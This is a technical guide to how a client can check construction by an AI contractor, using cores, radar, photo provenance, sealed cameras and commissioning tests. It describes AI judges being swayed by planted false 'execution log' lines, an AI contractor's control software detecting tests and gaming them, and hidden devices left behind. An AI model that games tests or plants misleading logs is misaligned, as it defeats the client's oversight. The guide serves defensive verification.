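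| Ground-penetrating radar | Radio echoes from bars, pipes and voids | Bar position within about 10 mm; depth within about 10% after calibration | Bar diameter; steel below a dense top layer | Count the bars in a slab and compare their spacing with the drawings |
| Rebound hammer | How far a spring-driven weight bounces off the surface | Strength within about 25% | Concrete more than about 30 mm deep | Find weak areas and choose where to drill |
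| Pile integrity test | Echo of a light hammer tap on the pile head | Length within 5% to 10% | Small defects; anything below a large one; missing steel | Check all 40 piles |
| Dynamic pile load test | Force and movement under a heavy blow | Often within about 20% of a slow load test | Long-term settlement; the untested piles | Test four piles that the client picks |

Cores are the best way to resolve a doubtful strength result. Drilling and site conditions usually leave them weaker than laboratory cylinders, so under the American concrete code, ACI 318, an area passes if three cores average at least 85% of the specified strength and none falls below 75%. For the data hall's 40 MPa concrete, those limits are 34 and 30 MPa.

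The rebound hammer is too inaccurate to replace cores, but an inspector can take dozens of readings in the time it takes to drill one core. Damp concrete gives low readings, and old concrete can give misleadingly high ones because its surface hardens. A good approach is to map the whole slab with the hammer, then drill cores where the readings are lowest and at a few random places. Cores from the low spots show how weak the worst concrete may be, and the random cores give a fairer estimate of the average. Cores need the same tags, signatures and independent laboratory as cylinders, because a contractor can swap them just as easily.

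Ultrasound is good at comparing one area of concrete with another. A pulse crosses 300 mm of sound concrete in about 75 microseconds if it travels at 4,000 metres per second. If it takes 90 microseconds in one place, its average speed there is only 3,330 metres per second, and the inspector should look for a void, a crack or weak concrete. Steel bars can speed up the pulse and hide the problem, so the inspector should first find them with radar and measure between them.

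Radar converts the time of an echo into a depth, and radio waves travel more slowly in damp concrete. Their speed is proportional to 1/√ε, where ε describes how strongly the material slows them. If the operator assumes a value of 6 for dry concrete and the true value is 9, every depth comes out 22% too large (√(9/6) = 1.22). A bar with 41 mm of concrete over it would seem to have 50 mm. Drilling down to one bar and measuring its depth lets the operator calculate the right speed for that part of the slab.

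None of these methods can confirm from the surface that a buried coupler is tight. Radar may show the bars on both sides of the coupler without showing how far either bar extends into it. At Hung Hom station, engineers had to break away the concrete before they could measure that length with ultrasound.

Pile tests have a similar weakness when used to measure length. A tap sends a wave down the pile, and the pile's length is the wave speed times the echo time, divided by two. If a pile should be 15 metres long and the operator assumes a speed of 4,000 metres per second, an echo after 7.5 milliseconds looks right. But if the true speed is 3,800 metres per second, the pile is only 14.25 metres long. The client's inspector should measure the depth of the hole with a weighted tape before the pour, which is much more accurate.

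For critical piles, the client can order cross-hole ultrasonic testing, in which a technician lowers a transmitter and a receiver down tubes inside the pile. It finds smaller defects than a hammer-tap test and gives their depth, though it reveals little about the concrete outside the ring of tubes. The crew has to fix the tubes to the steel cage before the pour, so the client must decide early.

A load test measures how much a pile can carry, which is what the client most wants to know about it. The data hall's piles must carry an average of 900 kN. If a dynamic test indicates 1,350 kN and the reading is 20% too high, the pile still carried 1,125 kN, well above that average. The blow in a dynamic test has to push the pile far enough into the ground to bring out its full resistance. If the pile barely moves, its true capacity may be higher than the result. In a static test, jacks load the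 pile slowly for hours or days. This is more accurate but costs more, so the client might do it on one pile and use the result to calibrate the dynamic tests.

As with the couplers, the client should keep its choice of the four test piles secret until the contractor has finished all 40.

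## Using photographs, scans and sensor data as evidence

Cameras, scanners and sensors can record the data hall day and night, while an inspector sees it for only a few hours at a time. A client can learn a lot from these records if it knows what each instrument measures and who controls it.

### What each instrument can measure

The accuracies below are rough guides for good equipment in skilled hands.

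| Record | What it can establish | Typical accuracy | Main blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated phone photograph | How something looked | Location within about 5 m under open sky, worse beside buildings | Size, unless there is a ruler in the picture; the true date and place, if someone has altered the phone's data |
| 360-degree site images compared with the building model | Which visible parts are in place, and in which week they appeared | Camera position within tens of centimetres | Fine detail, and anything the camera operator did not walk past |
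| Laser scan | Shape and position of surfaces | 2 to 5 mm for one scan at close range, 5 to 10 mm after joining several | Parts hidden behind other parts |
| Drone survey | Ground levels, earthworks, roofs | 2 to 5 cm with surveyed markers on the ground | Interiors, and ground under plants or water |
| Satellite image | Whether a large structure existed on a given date | Pixels of 30 to 50 cm in the best commercial images, 10 m in free European ones | Small parts, and everything under cloud |
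| Machine log | Where a machine's tool went, and when | 2 to 3 cm with corrected GPS | What the tool did to the material |
| Embedded sensor | Temperature, strain or moisture at one point | About 0.5 to 1 °C for temperature | Everything away from that point |

None of these instruments can identify a grade of steel. Except for the embedded sensor, none can detect what is behind a surface, so a client needs radar or ultrasound to look inside finished concrete.

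The client can work out beforehand whether a picture will be sharp enough. Some 360-degree cameras produce images 7,680 pixels wide. At a distance of 5 metres, those pixels cover a circle 31.4 metres round (2 × π × 5), so each one spans about 4 mm. The data hall's acceptance criterion allows a bar to stop 2 mm short of its full depth in the coupler, which is about half a pixel. The image can show that a coupler is there, but the client needs a close-up with a ruler to see how far the bar goes in.

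A laser scan is much better at measuring position. It would easily show that a pile's steel cage was 100 mm too low. But it might miss a swap of 32 mm bars for 28 mm ones, because the 4 mm difference is about as large as the scanner's error. An inspector with callipers would notice the swap at once.

Errors in a drone survey matter most when they are all in the same direction. If a survey puts the whole of a 1,000-square-metre site 30 mm too high, the calculated volume of earth is wrong by 30 cubic metres. The client's surveyor can catch this by measuring a few extra points on the ground and comparing them with the drone's figures.

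The 360-degree images are most useful for dating the work. If Tuesday's images show concrete covering the steel in pour 12, and the client didn't release that pour until Wednesday, somebody poured without a release.

### The Philippine ghost projects

The Philippine government paid for flood defences that inspectors later could not find, which Filipinos call ghost projects. In July 2025, President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. publicly accused officials and contractors of stealing from flood-control works. The investigative journalism centre PCIJ cites Senator Panfilo Lacson's estimate that ghost projects had cost about 180 billion pesos since 2016. Congressional investigators found that engineers in the public works department had carried kickbacks from contractors to legislators, which made the department's own completion reports nearly worthless.

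In October 2025 the new public works secretary, Vince Dizon, announced that inspectors had visited about 8,000 projects and identified 421 ghost projects, or 5.3%. The armed forces, the police and the planning department had identified them, according to the news site INQUIRER.net (*Dizon*, 2025). Two months later the armed forces announced a lower figure, 252 ghost projects among some 10,000, or 2.5%. These 10,000 were the military's part of 30,000 projects that it shared with the police (Nepomuceno, 2025, *AFP, PNP inspections discover 252 ‘ghost’ infra projects so far*).

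The October total pooled the findings of several bodies, while the December total covered only the military's inspections, so the later figure does not correct the earlier one. The armed forces gave no breakdown by region or year (Divina, 2025, *AFP confirms more than 200 ghost infra projects nationwide*), so outsiders can't tell how far the two lists overlap. Neither announcement described a random sample, so the percentages are not national rates.

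The word "ghost" was also used loosely. Manila Bulletin's *AFP flags 252 ghost projects in joint inspection of flood control infra* (2025) calls the 252 "suspected", and shows workers plastering a 96-million-peso structure that was labelled a ghost project because it was largely unfinished a year after officials declared it complete. In January 2026 the Justice Department recognised only 14 true ghost projects, according to Mendoza, Abarca and Clores (2026), in *DOJ Only 14 validated as true ghost infra projects*. Prosecutors probably need firmer proof than a site visit by soldiers provides. It is safest to treat the 421 as a list of sites that failed a first inspection.

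The national audit body, COA, looked more closely at a handful of contracts in Bulacan province. The Manila Times' *COA files reports of P275M in DPWH ghost projects, deficiencies to Ombudsman* (2026) describes how its auditors combined site visits, geotagged photographs (with coordinates stored in the file) and historical satellite images. At some sites they found no structure. In several cases, officials allegedly led them to a different place from the one in the approved plans. Elsewhere they found a wall in the right place, but satellite images showed that it had stood there before the contract began.

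Each of these methods would have missed something on its own. An auditor who went where the officials pointed would have seen a sound wall and passed it. Comparing coordinates with the plans exposes that trick, but not payment for an old wall, because the old wall is where the plans put it. To detect that, the auditors needed a picture from before the contract, which satellite companies had taken years earlier, before anyone knew it would be needed.

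The number of cases is still growing. In July 2026, PCIJ counted at least 45 people facing charges, 33 of them former public works officials. Investigators were also looking into a COA commissioner. By 6 November the Ombudsman, who prosecutes corrupt officials, had filed 79 flood-control cases. That month the anti-graft court refused to dismiss one of them, against former senator Ramon Revilla Jr. over an alleged ghost project worth 92.8 million pesos (Galvez, 2026, *Sandigan junks Revilla bid to dismiss malversation rap*).

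On 3 December the Ombudsman announced charges against a sitting congressman, Edwin Gardiola, over contracts worth 186 million pesos. The Ombudsman alleges that the progress reports were false and that the government paid before the work was complete (Orcullo, 2026, *Rep. Edwin Gardiola Faces Malversation Charges Over P186M Flood Control Contracts*). Gardiola had argued that he no longer had an interest in the construction firm. By October the treasury had recovered 866.38 million pesos (Murcia, 2026, *DOJ Recovers P866.38 Million in Misused Flood Control Funds, Strengthens Accountability*), less than 0.5% of Lacson's estimate of the loss.

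### Generated pictures and misplaced sensors

In the Indian city of Gurugram, residents complained about an illegal rubbish dump, and an assistant sanitation inspector was supposed to send workers to clear it. Instead he used AI to make photographs of a clean site and uploaded them to the complaints portal as proof, according to ThePrint's *Gurugram sanitation officer sacked for using AI images to ‘resolve’ issues* (2026). He admitted editing the pictures, and the city dismissed him. A colleague had used an app to fake his own phone's GPS position so that he appeared to be at work. OECD's *Gurugram Municipal Staff Fired for AI-Driven Fraud and Misconduct* (2026) reports four dismissals.

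The fraud came out because somebody complained that the rubbish was still there. A client can't count on a complaint like that to expose fraud in a building, because passers-by can't see the couplers inside a slab. Once the concrete has set, the only picture of the steel may be a generated one that makes it look good.

Debevoise's *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026) suggests that insurers ask for the original image files and for several photographs from different angles and distances, with a familiar object for scale. These requests would stop a careless forger, but an AI contractor can generate ten consistent views of the same coupler with a ruler in each, and write plausible camera data into the files. Requiring a card with that day's secret code in the picture rules out old photographs, but an image generator can draw the card too.

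Genuine photographs can also mislead if the contractor photographs only its good couplers. The client should therefore choose which couplers the contractor photographs, using the same random draw as for a physical inspection.

Sensors have a similar weakness, because each one measures only the spot where it is placed. Concrete heats up as it hardens, and engineers often limit the core temperature to about 70 °C, because hotter concrete can crack years later. Suppose the core of a thick section reaches 75 °C while the edge stays at 55 °C. If a machine tied the sensor 50 mm from the edge, it will correctly read 55 °C, and the record will show a temperature well within the limit. Recalibrating the sensor would not help, because it is already accurate, so somebody has to measure its position before the pour.

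Mumbai's drain-cleaning programme shows how a client can make pictures harder to misuse. Contractors have to upload photographs and videos from before, during and after the work, with a live location, and the city doesn't pay for trips that its AI system can't verify. The Free Press Journal's *BMC Saves ₹15 Crore Using AI To Monitor Stormwater Drain Desilting* reports savings of about 150 million rupees in a year, from a system that cost about 2.5 million. Some of that saving could come from genuine trips that the software wrongly rejected. The city also weighs each truck, so a contractor would have to fake a weight as well as a picture. ThePrint describes how a machine reads the number plate, logs the time and takes images of the load.

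### What a signed photograph proves

C2PA, a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, is meant to make pictures traceable. A camera that supports it computes a hash of each image and signs the hash with a secret key. A certificate links that key to the manufacturer. Anyone who receives the file can recompute the hash and check it against the signature. If even one pixel has changed, the two no longer match.

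A valid signature therefore proves only that a device with the right key signed this exact file, not that the couplers in the picture belong to pour 12 or even exist. A camera pointed at a high-quality screen will sign a photograph of whatever the screen shows.

A camera's signature doesn't always prove that the camera took the picture. On 27 August 2025, Nikon released software that added C2PA signing to its Z6 III camera. About a week later a user, Adam Horshack, showed how to make the camera sign a picture it had not taken, without breaking the cryptography. He copied an image file from another camera onto the memory card, then used the multiple-exposure function to combine it with a black frame. heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* explains that the Z6 III signed the result as its own.

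Nikon confirmed the fault on 4 September and suspended the service, according to the email to users reproduced in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice*. It then revoked all the certificates it had issued, but revocation only affects software that checks for it. Horshack showed that other checking sites still accepted the false images, according to heise online's *Photo news*. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) concluded that the checking tools would have to change too.

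Revocation also hurt honest photographers, whose pictures lost their proof of authenticity. If the data hall's client had relied on such a camera for the first ten pours, it would have been left with doubtful pictures of steel that nobody could photograph again. Signed images are still worth having because they cost little and make later editing much harder. The client should also store its own hash of every file on the day it arrives, so that it can show the file hasn't changed since, whatever happens to the manufacturer's certificates.

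### Instruments that belong to the inspecting side

Nuclear inspectors have faced a harder version of this problem for decades, because the country under inspection owns the plant and employs everyone in it. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, works on the principle that the inspecting side owns and seals its instruments and can authenticate their data. The agency's surveillance cameras sign their data and sit in housings that reveal tampering. Inspectors close containers with individually identifiable seals and later check whether anyone has opened or replaced them. When the agency shares an instrument with the plant's operator, it still needs its own way to confirm that the data are genuine.

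If a camera fails or a seal breaks, the inspectors can't assume that nothing happened in the meantime, so they may have to measure the material again. Building clients, by contrast, tend to treat a night of missing video as a technical nuisance.

For the data hall, this means the client buys the cameras, fixes them in sealed boxes, and gives them their own batteries and mobile connection. The AI contractor needs electricity and network access to run its machines, but it shouldn't be able to switch off the client's cameras by cutting either one. The client's assistant places the temperature sensors and photographs each one beside a ruler.

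Some logs come from equipment the client doesn't own, such as drilling rigs and excavators, and the operator can rewrite them before the client sees them. To address this kind of problem, *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that the service receiving an agent's request sign a receipt with its own key and publish it in a public log, in an encrypted form that only the owner can read.

The concrete plant could issue a receipt for each delivery to the data hall. If an agent never places an order, there will be no receipt, so the client has to know how many to expect. With 40 piles and 30 other pours, there should be receipts for 70 placements. The plant could also collude with the operator. Figuera acknowledges both problems and adds that most services have no reason to issue receipts yet. A client can give the plant a reason by making receipts a condition of buying the concrete.

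### How well AI systems read the evidence

Five cameras taking one picture a minute produce 7,200 pictures a day, so an AI system will have to look at most of them. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) measured how well 13 AI detectors could tell from images whether a robot had succeeded. It contains 2,197 attempts from 14 public collections, and three quarters of the failures happened naturally.

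The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, achieved a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing gives 0.50. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a model recognises. The models did well when an object visibly moved or failed to move. But none exceeded 0.60 on assembly tasks that depended on physical contact, such as checking whether a part had gone fully into its socket, which is the same kind of task as checking a bar in a coupler.

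The models also tended to answer "success" when the pictures were unclear, and their wrong answers tended to come with longer reasoning. Detectors built specifically for robot failures did worse than nearly all the general-purpose models. Cropping the pictures to the relevant part raised the best model's score by 2.4 percentage points.

Suppose such a judge examines pictures of all 2,000 couplers, 40 of which are bad. The last row shows the result if it leans towards "success", accepting 95% of the good couplers and catching 25% of the bad ones, rates that also average 0.60.

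| AI judge | Bad couplers found | Good couplers wrongly flagged | Bad share among those passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy 0.77, equal errors | 31 of 40 | 451 | 0.6% |
| Balanced accuracy 0.60, equal errors | 24 of 40 | 784 | 1.3% |
| Balanced accuracy 0.60, leaning towards "success" | 10 of 40 | 98 | 1.6% |

The last judge only lowers the share of bad couplers from 2% to 1.6%, though it would seem the most pleasant to work with because it raises few alarms.

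Several of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably do better. *Execution Logs Sway VLM Judges of Robot Progress* (Zhao and Yang, 2026) tested newer models on an easier question, whether a robot was moving towards its goal or away from it. The models were right in 78% to 95% of cases when they saw only the pictures.

Zhao and Yang then added one false line from an "execution log", a record of what the robot's software had supposedly done. They counted only clips where the robot was losing progress and the judge had been right with the pictures both in order and reversed, which suggests that the judge had followed the movement. The false line, which reported progress, overturned 32 of GPT-6.1 Sol's 91 correct verdicts, while a neutral line overturned none. Across the three judges, the false line overturned correct verdicts 10 to 35 percentage points more often than the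 neutral one.

In one clip, the robot was supposed to pass a pen from its left arm to its right. Qwen3.7 Flash correctly noted that the right arm never took the pen, but it changed its verdict after reading a false log line that recorded the transfer as complete, and it cited the log as its reason. False completion messages like this one, chosen because they had worked once, overturned 37 of Qwen's 73 correct verdicts but had no detectable effect on Gemini 3.8 Flash.

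Other work suggests that the effect varies a lot between models. In *Don't Read the Log*, Xu (2026) tested models that judge generated video. With a supportive log, three open-weight judges accepted between 78% and 90% of clips that narrowly failed the requirement, while GPT-5.4-mini accepted 14%, hardly more than its 12% with no log. Since a later GPT model was easy to sway in the robot tests, a client can't rely on the brand and should test its own judge by giving it a few false log lines.

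A warning that the log might be wrong cut GPT-6.1 Sol's overturned verdicts from 32 to one, but it also made the judges less responsive to true logs. Zhao and Yang recommend withholding the log when the question is what the pictures show.

The AI judge for the data hall must see the raw evidence but never the builder's account of it. The client removes captions, status messages and coloured overlays, and renames files, because a name like "coupler_0412_tight.jpg" also contains the builder's claim. Photographs must exclude any "PASS" painted beside a coupler. The judge still needs the acceptance criterion, which should come from the client's copy. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot system in which about a quarter of the failed attempts involved a success test that was missing from the instruction or contradicted it.

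The contractor's log is useful once the judge has given its verdict. If the log lists a coupler as tight but the judge marked it as missing, a person should go and look.

Human inspection is still necessary because better evidence usually takes more effort to get. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) reviews about 150 methods of checking robots and finds that the easier, earlier and more frequent a check is, the less you can conclude about the task from a good score. A robot's own confidence takes almost no effort to obtain but is only indirectly related to success. Human judgement takes the most effort and comes closest to what the client wants to know, although people can be inconsistent.

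### An evidence plan for the data hall

The plan below uses cheap records to cover the whole site and leaves the questions they can't answer to people and laboratories.

| Stage | Record the client makes | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before work starts | Drone survey, ground photographs, an archived satellite image | What was already on the site | Condition of the soil |
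| Piling | Sealed cameras covering every pile position; delivery records from the concrete plant | When each of the 40 holes got its steel and concrete | Depth of the hole, details of the cage, soundness of the pile |
| Steel before each pour | Laser scan; close-ups with a ruler of couplers drawn by lot | Position and spacing of visible bars, depth in the photographed couplers | Torque, steel grade, small differences in bar diameter |
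| During and after each pour | Camera on the pour; temperature sensors at the core and the edge | Whether the pour followed its release, and how hot those points became | Strength |
| Pipes and cables before covering | Weekly 360-degree walk | Where each one runs, and when a panel covered it | Leaks, loose connections |

The client's surveyor sets out fixed reference points before the contractor arrives, and everybody measures from those. Otherwise the contractor's machines and the client's scanner could use the same wrong starting point, and their measurements would match even if the building were half a metre out of place.

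For each pour, the client selects which couplers to photograph, using the same procedure as for physical inspections. The client's assistant takes the close-ups, and the files go straight to storage that the AI contractor can't access. The AI judge then answers "met", "not met" or "can't tell" for each coupler. The "can't tell" option matters because AI judges tend to report success when a picture is unclear. When the judge gives that answer, an inspector should check the coupler in person. A person also needs to recheck a random sample of the couplers that the judge passes, as with any other AI inspector.

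If the cameras miss an hour of a pour, the client should treat that hour as unobserved. It can then drill a core or scan the area instead of accepting the contractor's video as a replacement. A single gap is probably due to a flat battery, but the client should investigate if gaps keep coinciding with pours.

A client that can't afford the whole plan should pay first for the close-ups and the pour cameras, because nobody can take those pictures later. The satellite images can wait because the satellite company will still have them in its archive in ten years.

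## Testing the finished works and looking for unrequested additions

Inspections during the work can show that the data hall has the right steel, pipes and cables, but not that its power and cooling will keep 500 kilowatts of servers running under difficult conditions. To find that out, the client commissions the hall, which means running the finished systems through planned tests before accepting them.

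### From the factory to a staged power cut

Servers shut down within a fraction of a second of losing power. The data hall therefore has batteries, which take over instantly and last five minutes, and diesel generators, which start within seconds and run as long as they have fuel. The cooling system has one more unit than it needs, so it can still cool the hall if any one unit fails.

FMJ's *Beyond Traditional* describes seven levels of data centre commissioning, from Level 0 (planning) to Level 6 (handover), with the tests in between. The table applies these levels to the data hall. The factory run comes from a specification for US Department of Veterans Affairs buildings on the design site WBDG (2023). The voltage limits follow Michigan State University's *Engine Generators*, and the ten-second start follows the American fire standard NFPA 110. The other values are invented or come from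 the acceptance criteria set out earlier.

| Level | Test in the data hall | Pass value |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Factory | The maker runs each generator on an artificial load | Two hours at 100% of rated power and four at 80%, with readings every 20 minutes |
| 2. Delivery and installation | Inspectors check every electrical joint and put the cooling pipes under pressure | Every joint at the maker's torque; no pressure loss in four hours |
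| 3. Start-up | Each machine runs on site for the first time, and each sensor gets a check | Every temperature sensor within 0.5 °C of the client's thermometer |
| 4. Each system alone | A generator takes its full load in one step; the cooling runs against 500 kW of heaters | Voltage back to normal within two seconds, then steady within 2%; no server inlet above 26.5 °C with one cooling unit off |
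| 5. All systems together | The client cuts the mains at full load, with the engines cold | Generators carry the load within ten seconds; heaters never lose power; no inlet above 26.5 °C |

The client has to include these values in the factory order. An older US military guide specification, UFGS, lists three to five seconds as a typical recovery time after a full-load step, so an ordinary generator could miss the two-second limit.

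During Level 5 testing, nobody may intervene to make the equipment work. The South Dakota Department of Health's *Emergency and Standby Power Systems Installation Acceptance* has the tester open every switch that feeds the building, then record how long the engine takes to start.

This test can expose faults that the earlier ones miss. Suppose the data hall's generators take over after 10 seconds and the cooling units need another 60 seconds to restart. Both meet their own specifications. Meanwhile the batteries keep the servers running, and the servers give off 500 kilojoules of heat every second. If the hall is 4 metres high, it holds about 4,800 kg of air, and warming a kilogram of air by 1 °C takes about 1 kilojoule. If all the heat stayed in the air, the temperature would rise by

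500 × 70 ÷ 4,800 = 7.3 °C.

A room at 22 °C would reach 29 °C, well over the limit. Walls and racks absorb some of the heat, so the real rise would be smaller, but the client needs the staged power cut to measure it.

Commissioning can also improve equipment that already works. FMJ describes a 12-megawatt data centre where the fan controls on the cooling towers overreacted and made the water temperature swing. After engineers retuned the controls, the plant used about 9% less electricity for the same cooling.

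The client should attend the important tests even where the authorities don't. The City of Columbus's *Construction Industry Communication 21 Level 1 Emergency Power Supply System Testing* requires a generator to run for two hours at full load before anyone occupies the building. The city's inspector need not watch, and the electrical contractor may supply the document proving that the test took place. For the data hall, this could mean that the AI contractor certifies its own work.

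### What a passed test leaves open

A test shows how the hall behaved under one set of conditions. If the client tests the cooling on a 15 °C day, the result is little evidence of how it will perform on a 38 °C day, when the units have to push heat into much warmer air. The client can simulate hot weather, as the engineers at the 12-megawatt site did, or leave part of the test until summer.

The heaters are also an imperfect substitute for servers, which have internal fans that pull air through the racks. Mission Critical's *Row-level testing method* warns that separate heaters distort the airflow, and recommends simulators that fit inside the racks and have adjustable fans. A hall that passes with heaters standing in the aisles could still have hot spots once the servers are installed.

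A pass result alone also doesn't show the safety margin. Two cooling systems might both pass at 500 kW even though one would fail at 510 kW and the other at 700 kW. The client should record the actual temperatures and, if the makers allow it, raise the load in steps to perhaps 550 kW.

Reliability takes far longer to measure. If a generator starts in all ten tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as one in four. Ruling out a failure rate above 1% takes about 300 starts without a failure. Hospitals keep collecting this evidence after they open. *Emergency Generator 4-hour Load Test*, from the Joint Commission, which accredits many American hospitals, lists a monthly run of 30 minutes at 30% load or more. At one start a month, 300 starts take 25 years. A second generator gives quicker protection. If each fails to start 5% of the time for unrelated reasons, both fail only once in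 400 attempts. However, a fault in control software that they share could stop both.

A 24-hour test covers only about 0.01% of a 25-year life, so the client still depends on the material criteria and laboratory tests described earlier to judge durability.

A pass also goes out of date. Under Uptime Institute's *Award Terms and Conditions*, the certificate for a finished data centre is valid only until somebody modifies the facility. The data hall's client should count a change to the control software as a modification, because an AI contractor with remote access could change that software overnight.

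### When the controls can recognise a test

Preparation can ruin a test even if nobody means to cheat. Joint Commission's *Generator* (2016) treats a monthly test as invalid if staff start the generator and let it run before switching the load over, because in a real power cut the engine would be cold. Control software can make similar preparations automatically when it detects signs of a test.

Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that could do this. American regulators measure a car's exhaust in a laboratory, where the car runs on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds. In 2013 a research group, the International Council on Clean Transportation, hired engineers from West Virginia University to measure three diesel cars on the road with portable instruments. The group hoped to show European regulators how clean American diesels were.

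Both Volkswagens in the study passed their laboratory emissions tests. On the road, the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and the Passat 5 to 20 times. A BMW mostly stayed within the limit, so the instruments and the traffic probably didn't cause the Volkswagens' high readings.

The engineers published their results in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and that December it recalled cars to update their software. California's regulator tested some of the updated cars and still found excess emissions. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators had threatened to withhold approval of its 2016 models. The software had detected tests by monitoring the car's speed, the engine's running time, the air pressure and the steering wheel, which nobody turns when a car is tested on rollers.

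The two cars had passed on the California regulator's own equipment, so independent instruments are not enough if the machine can detect a test. The client of the data hall should still use them.

The hall's control software could detect a test from several signs. Heaters draw steady power while servers' power draw fluctuates, the test is in the site calendar, and a commissioning engineer logs in shortly before it starts. Suppose the software runs every fan at full speed when the load is steady, then slows the fans after handover to stay within the contract's electricity limit. The hall would pass the temperature test in one week and meet the electricity limit over the year, but it would never do both at the same time. An AI contractor could arrive at this workaround by trial and error, as it could with the others for the cooling test.

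The client's best defence is a test the builder has not seen. Its engineer could list 12 failures, such as a stuck valve or a dead sensor, and pick four at random on the day of the test. The heaters should reproduce the uneven load of real servers. The engineer should also repeat the official test without announcing it or logging in. If two announced runs peak at 25.1 °C and 25.3 °C and the unannounced one reaches 27.8 °C, the difference is probably not due to chance.

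Surprise power cuts should happen in the weeks before the servers are installed, because afterwards they could cause the outage the client fears. Once the servers are in, the client can keep measuring load, temperature and electricity on its own meters and compare the readings from a hot July afternoon with those from the acceptance test. The contract should state in advance how large a difference is acceptable. Volkswagen could offer explanations for more than a year partly because nobody had agreed on what a road measurement would prove.

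Two cheap precautions limit the damage if the software still does something it shouldn't. The client can install the control software from its own stored copy and check the hash, as with the drawings. It can also wire in a simple thermostat that turns on every fan at 26 °C, regardless of the software's commands.

### Looking for things nobody ordered

All of these tests start from a list of things the hall should do. A battery cabinet with a hidden radio inside would pass every one because it would still supply power. Random sampling is also hard to apply to unrequested additions. They don't appear on the drawings, so the client can't number them as it could 2,000 couplers.

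Some additions would be innocent. An AI contractor might leave a modem in place for maintenance, or extra sensors to collect training data for its next model. But an operator that wanted to spy on the client, or an intruder who had taken over the agent, could also leave devices behind.

### The US embassy in Moscow

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on terms for building new embassies in each other's capitals. Soviet builders would supply the materials and put up the structure of the American office building, according to U.S. Embassy Moscow's *About the Embassy*. Construction began in 1979.

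The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on Security at the United States Missions in Moscow* (1987) says that Soviet factories cast the concrete parts for the US embassy off site, with no American supervision. On site, 20 to 30 US Navy builders watched 600 to 800 Soviet labourers. At the Soviet embassy in Washington, about 30 Soviet staff watched 100 American workers, inspected all materials before use and accepted only concrete poured on site. The Americans in Moscow had cameras and perimeter sensors, but a series of "mishaps" soon disabled them.

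Victor Sheymov, a KGB defector, warned in 1980 that the KGB would embed listening devices in the Moscow embassy's concrete and steel. Independent evidence arrived in 1982, but work continued until August 1985. In *Introduction to 'Embassy Moscow'*, Hyde (1990), the senior Republican on the House Intelligence Committee, blames the slow response partly on American intelligence agencies' confidence that they could find and disable any bug.

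Searchers then found reinforcing bars that doubled as transmitters, and devices where steel beams met. *Cleaning the Bug House* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2012) reports that workers had also thrown loose diodes, wrenches and pipes into the concrete to confuse scanners and metal detectors. A senator told reporters that experts expected to need two to five years just to learn whether they could neutralise the system (Christian Science Monitor, *SPYING. Panel*). *Embassy Moscow* (Hyde, 1990) explains that by 1990 further searching had become prohibitively slow and expensive, and engineers worried that removing devices was weakening the building.

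Checking the strength of the same building was easier than searching it for bugs, because the engineers from the National Bureau of Standards knew what a sound joint looks like. The people hunting for bugs had no such description to work from, and the builder had planted false leads. The bureau's *Report to Congress on the Structural Assessment of the New U.S. Embassy* (1987) identified unfilled joints between columns, columns that needed bracing, and cracked parapets. It estimated that repairs would cost about $1.46 million at Washington prices and take less than a year.

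The Senate committee recommended demolition in 1987, when the government had spent $23 million of the building's $65 million budget. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported an estimate that removing the devices and meeting security standards would cost $90 million. By 1990, the options had become much more expensive.

| Option in 1990 | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Replace the top three floors | $202 million |
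| Replace the top five floors | $225 million |
| Demolish and rebuild | $270 million |
| Finish the building and add a secure annex | $320 million to $350 million |

Hyde, who listed these figures, called them unreliable. GAO's *U.S. Embassy, Moscow* (1990) warned that the $270 million could be too low because the design was incomplete.

In December 1991 the head of the KGB, Vadim Bakatin, gave the American ambassador, Robert Strauss, the plans of the bugging system and a case of devices. Strauss replied that people would suspect Bakatin of keeping back a quarter of them. An operator's list of everything its AI installed has the same weakness, because it can help an inspector find the listed items but can't prove that the list is complete.

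The United States eventually removed the top of the building down to the sixth-floor slab and added four new floors and a penthouse. Builders with top-secret clearance did the work, using materials that armed guards escorted from Finland. The lower floors, which might still contain devices, were used for public business and less sensitive work. The embassy opened in May 2000. Air & Space Forces Magazine puts the total cost at more than $370 million.

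### Controlling what comes in and who closes the walls

Congress responded in December 1987 with a law, reproduced in the notes to *Section 4852*, that requires a security certification before work starts on any American building abroad meant for classified activities. The State Department's *12 FAM 360 Construction Security Certification Program* (2002) describes the certification as an assurance to Congress that the department has taken adequate steps.

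The most detailed public rules cover SCIFs, the rooms where US agencies handle their most sensitive intelligence. These rules are in the *ICD ICS 705 Tech Spec*. Version 1.5.1 is still in force, although a revision is on the way, according to the property firm Cushman & Wakefield. For SCIFs abroad, the rules set separate controls for people and materials.

Construction surveillance technicians, who have top-secret clearance and know the building trades, watch the workers who have no clearance. They start when construction does, or earlier, and watch while workers fill trenches. Only Americans with clearance may close up the walls, fit the boards and paint, so someone with clearance is the last to see inside a wall even if a bricklayer without clearance built it under observation.

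The rules for materials depend on whether anyone can inspect them. A plain steel stud is easy to check, so the builder may buy it from an ordinary American supplier, inspect it and lock it in a guarded store. An item that nobody on site can check has to arrive by a secure route. A cleared American buying such an item locally picks it at random from shelf stock, typically choosing among three or more suppliers, without giving notice or hinting at its purpose. The buyer should also avoid returning to the same shop, since a hostile intelligence service could notice the pattern.

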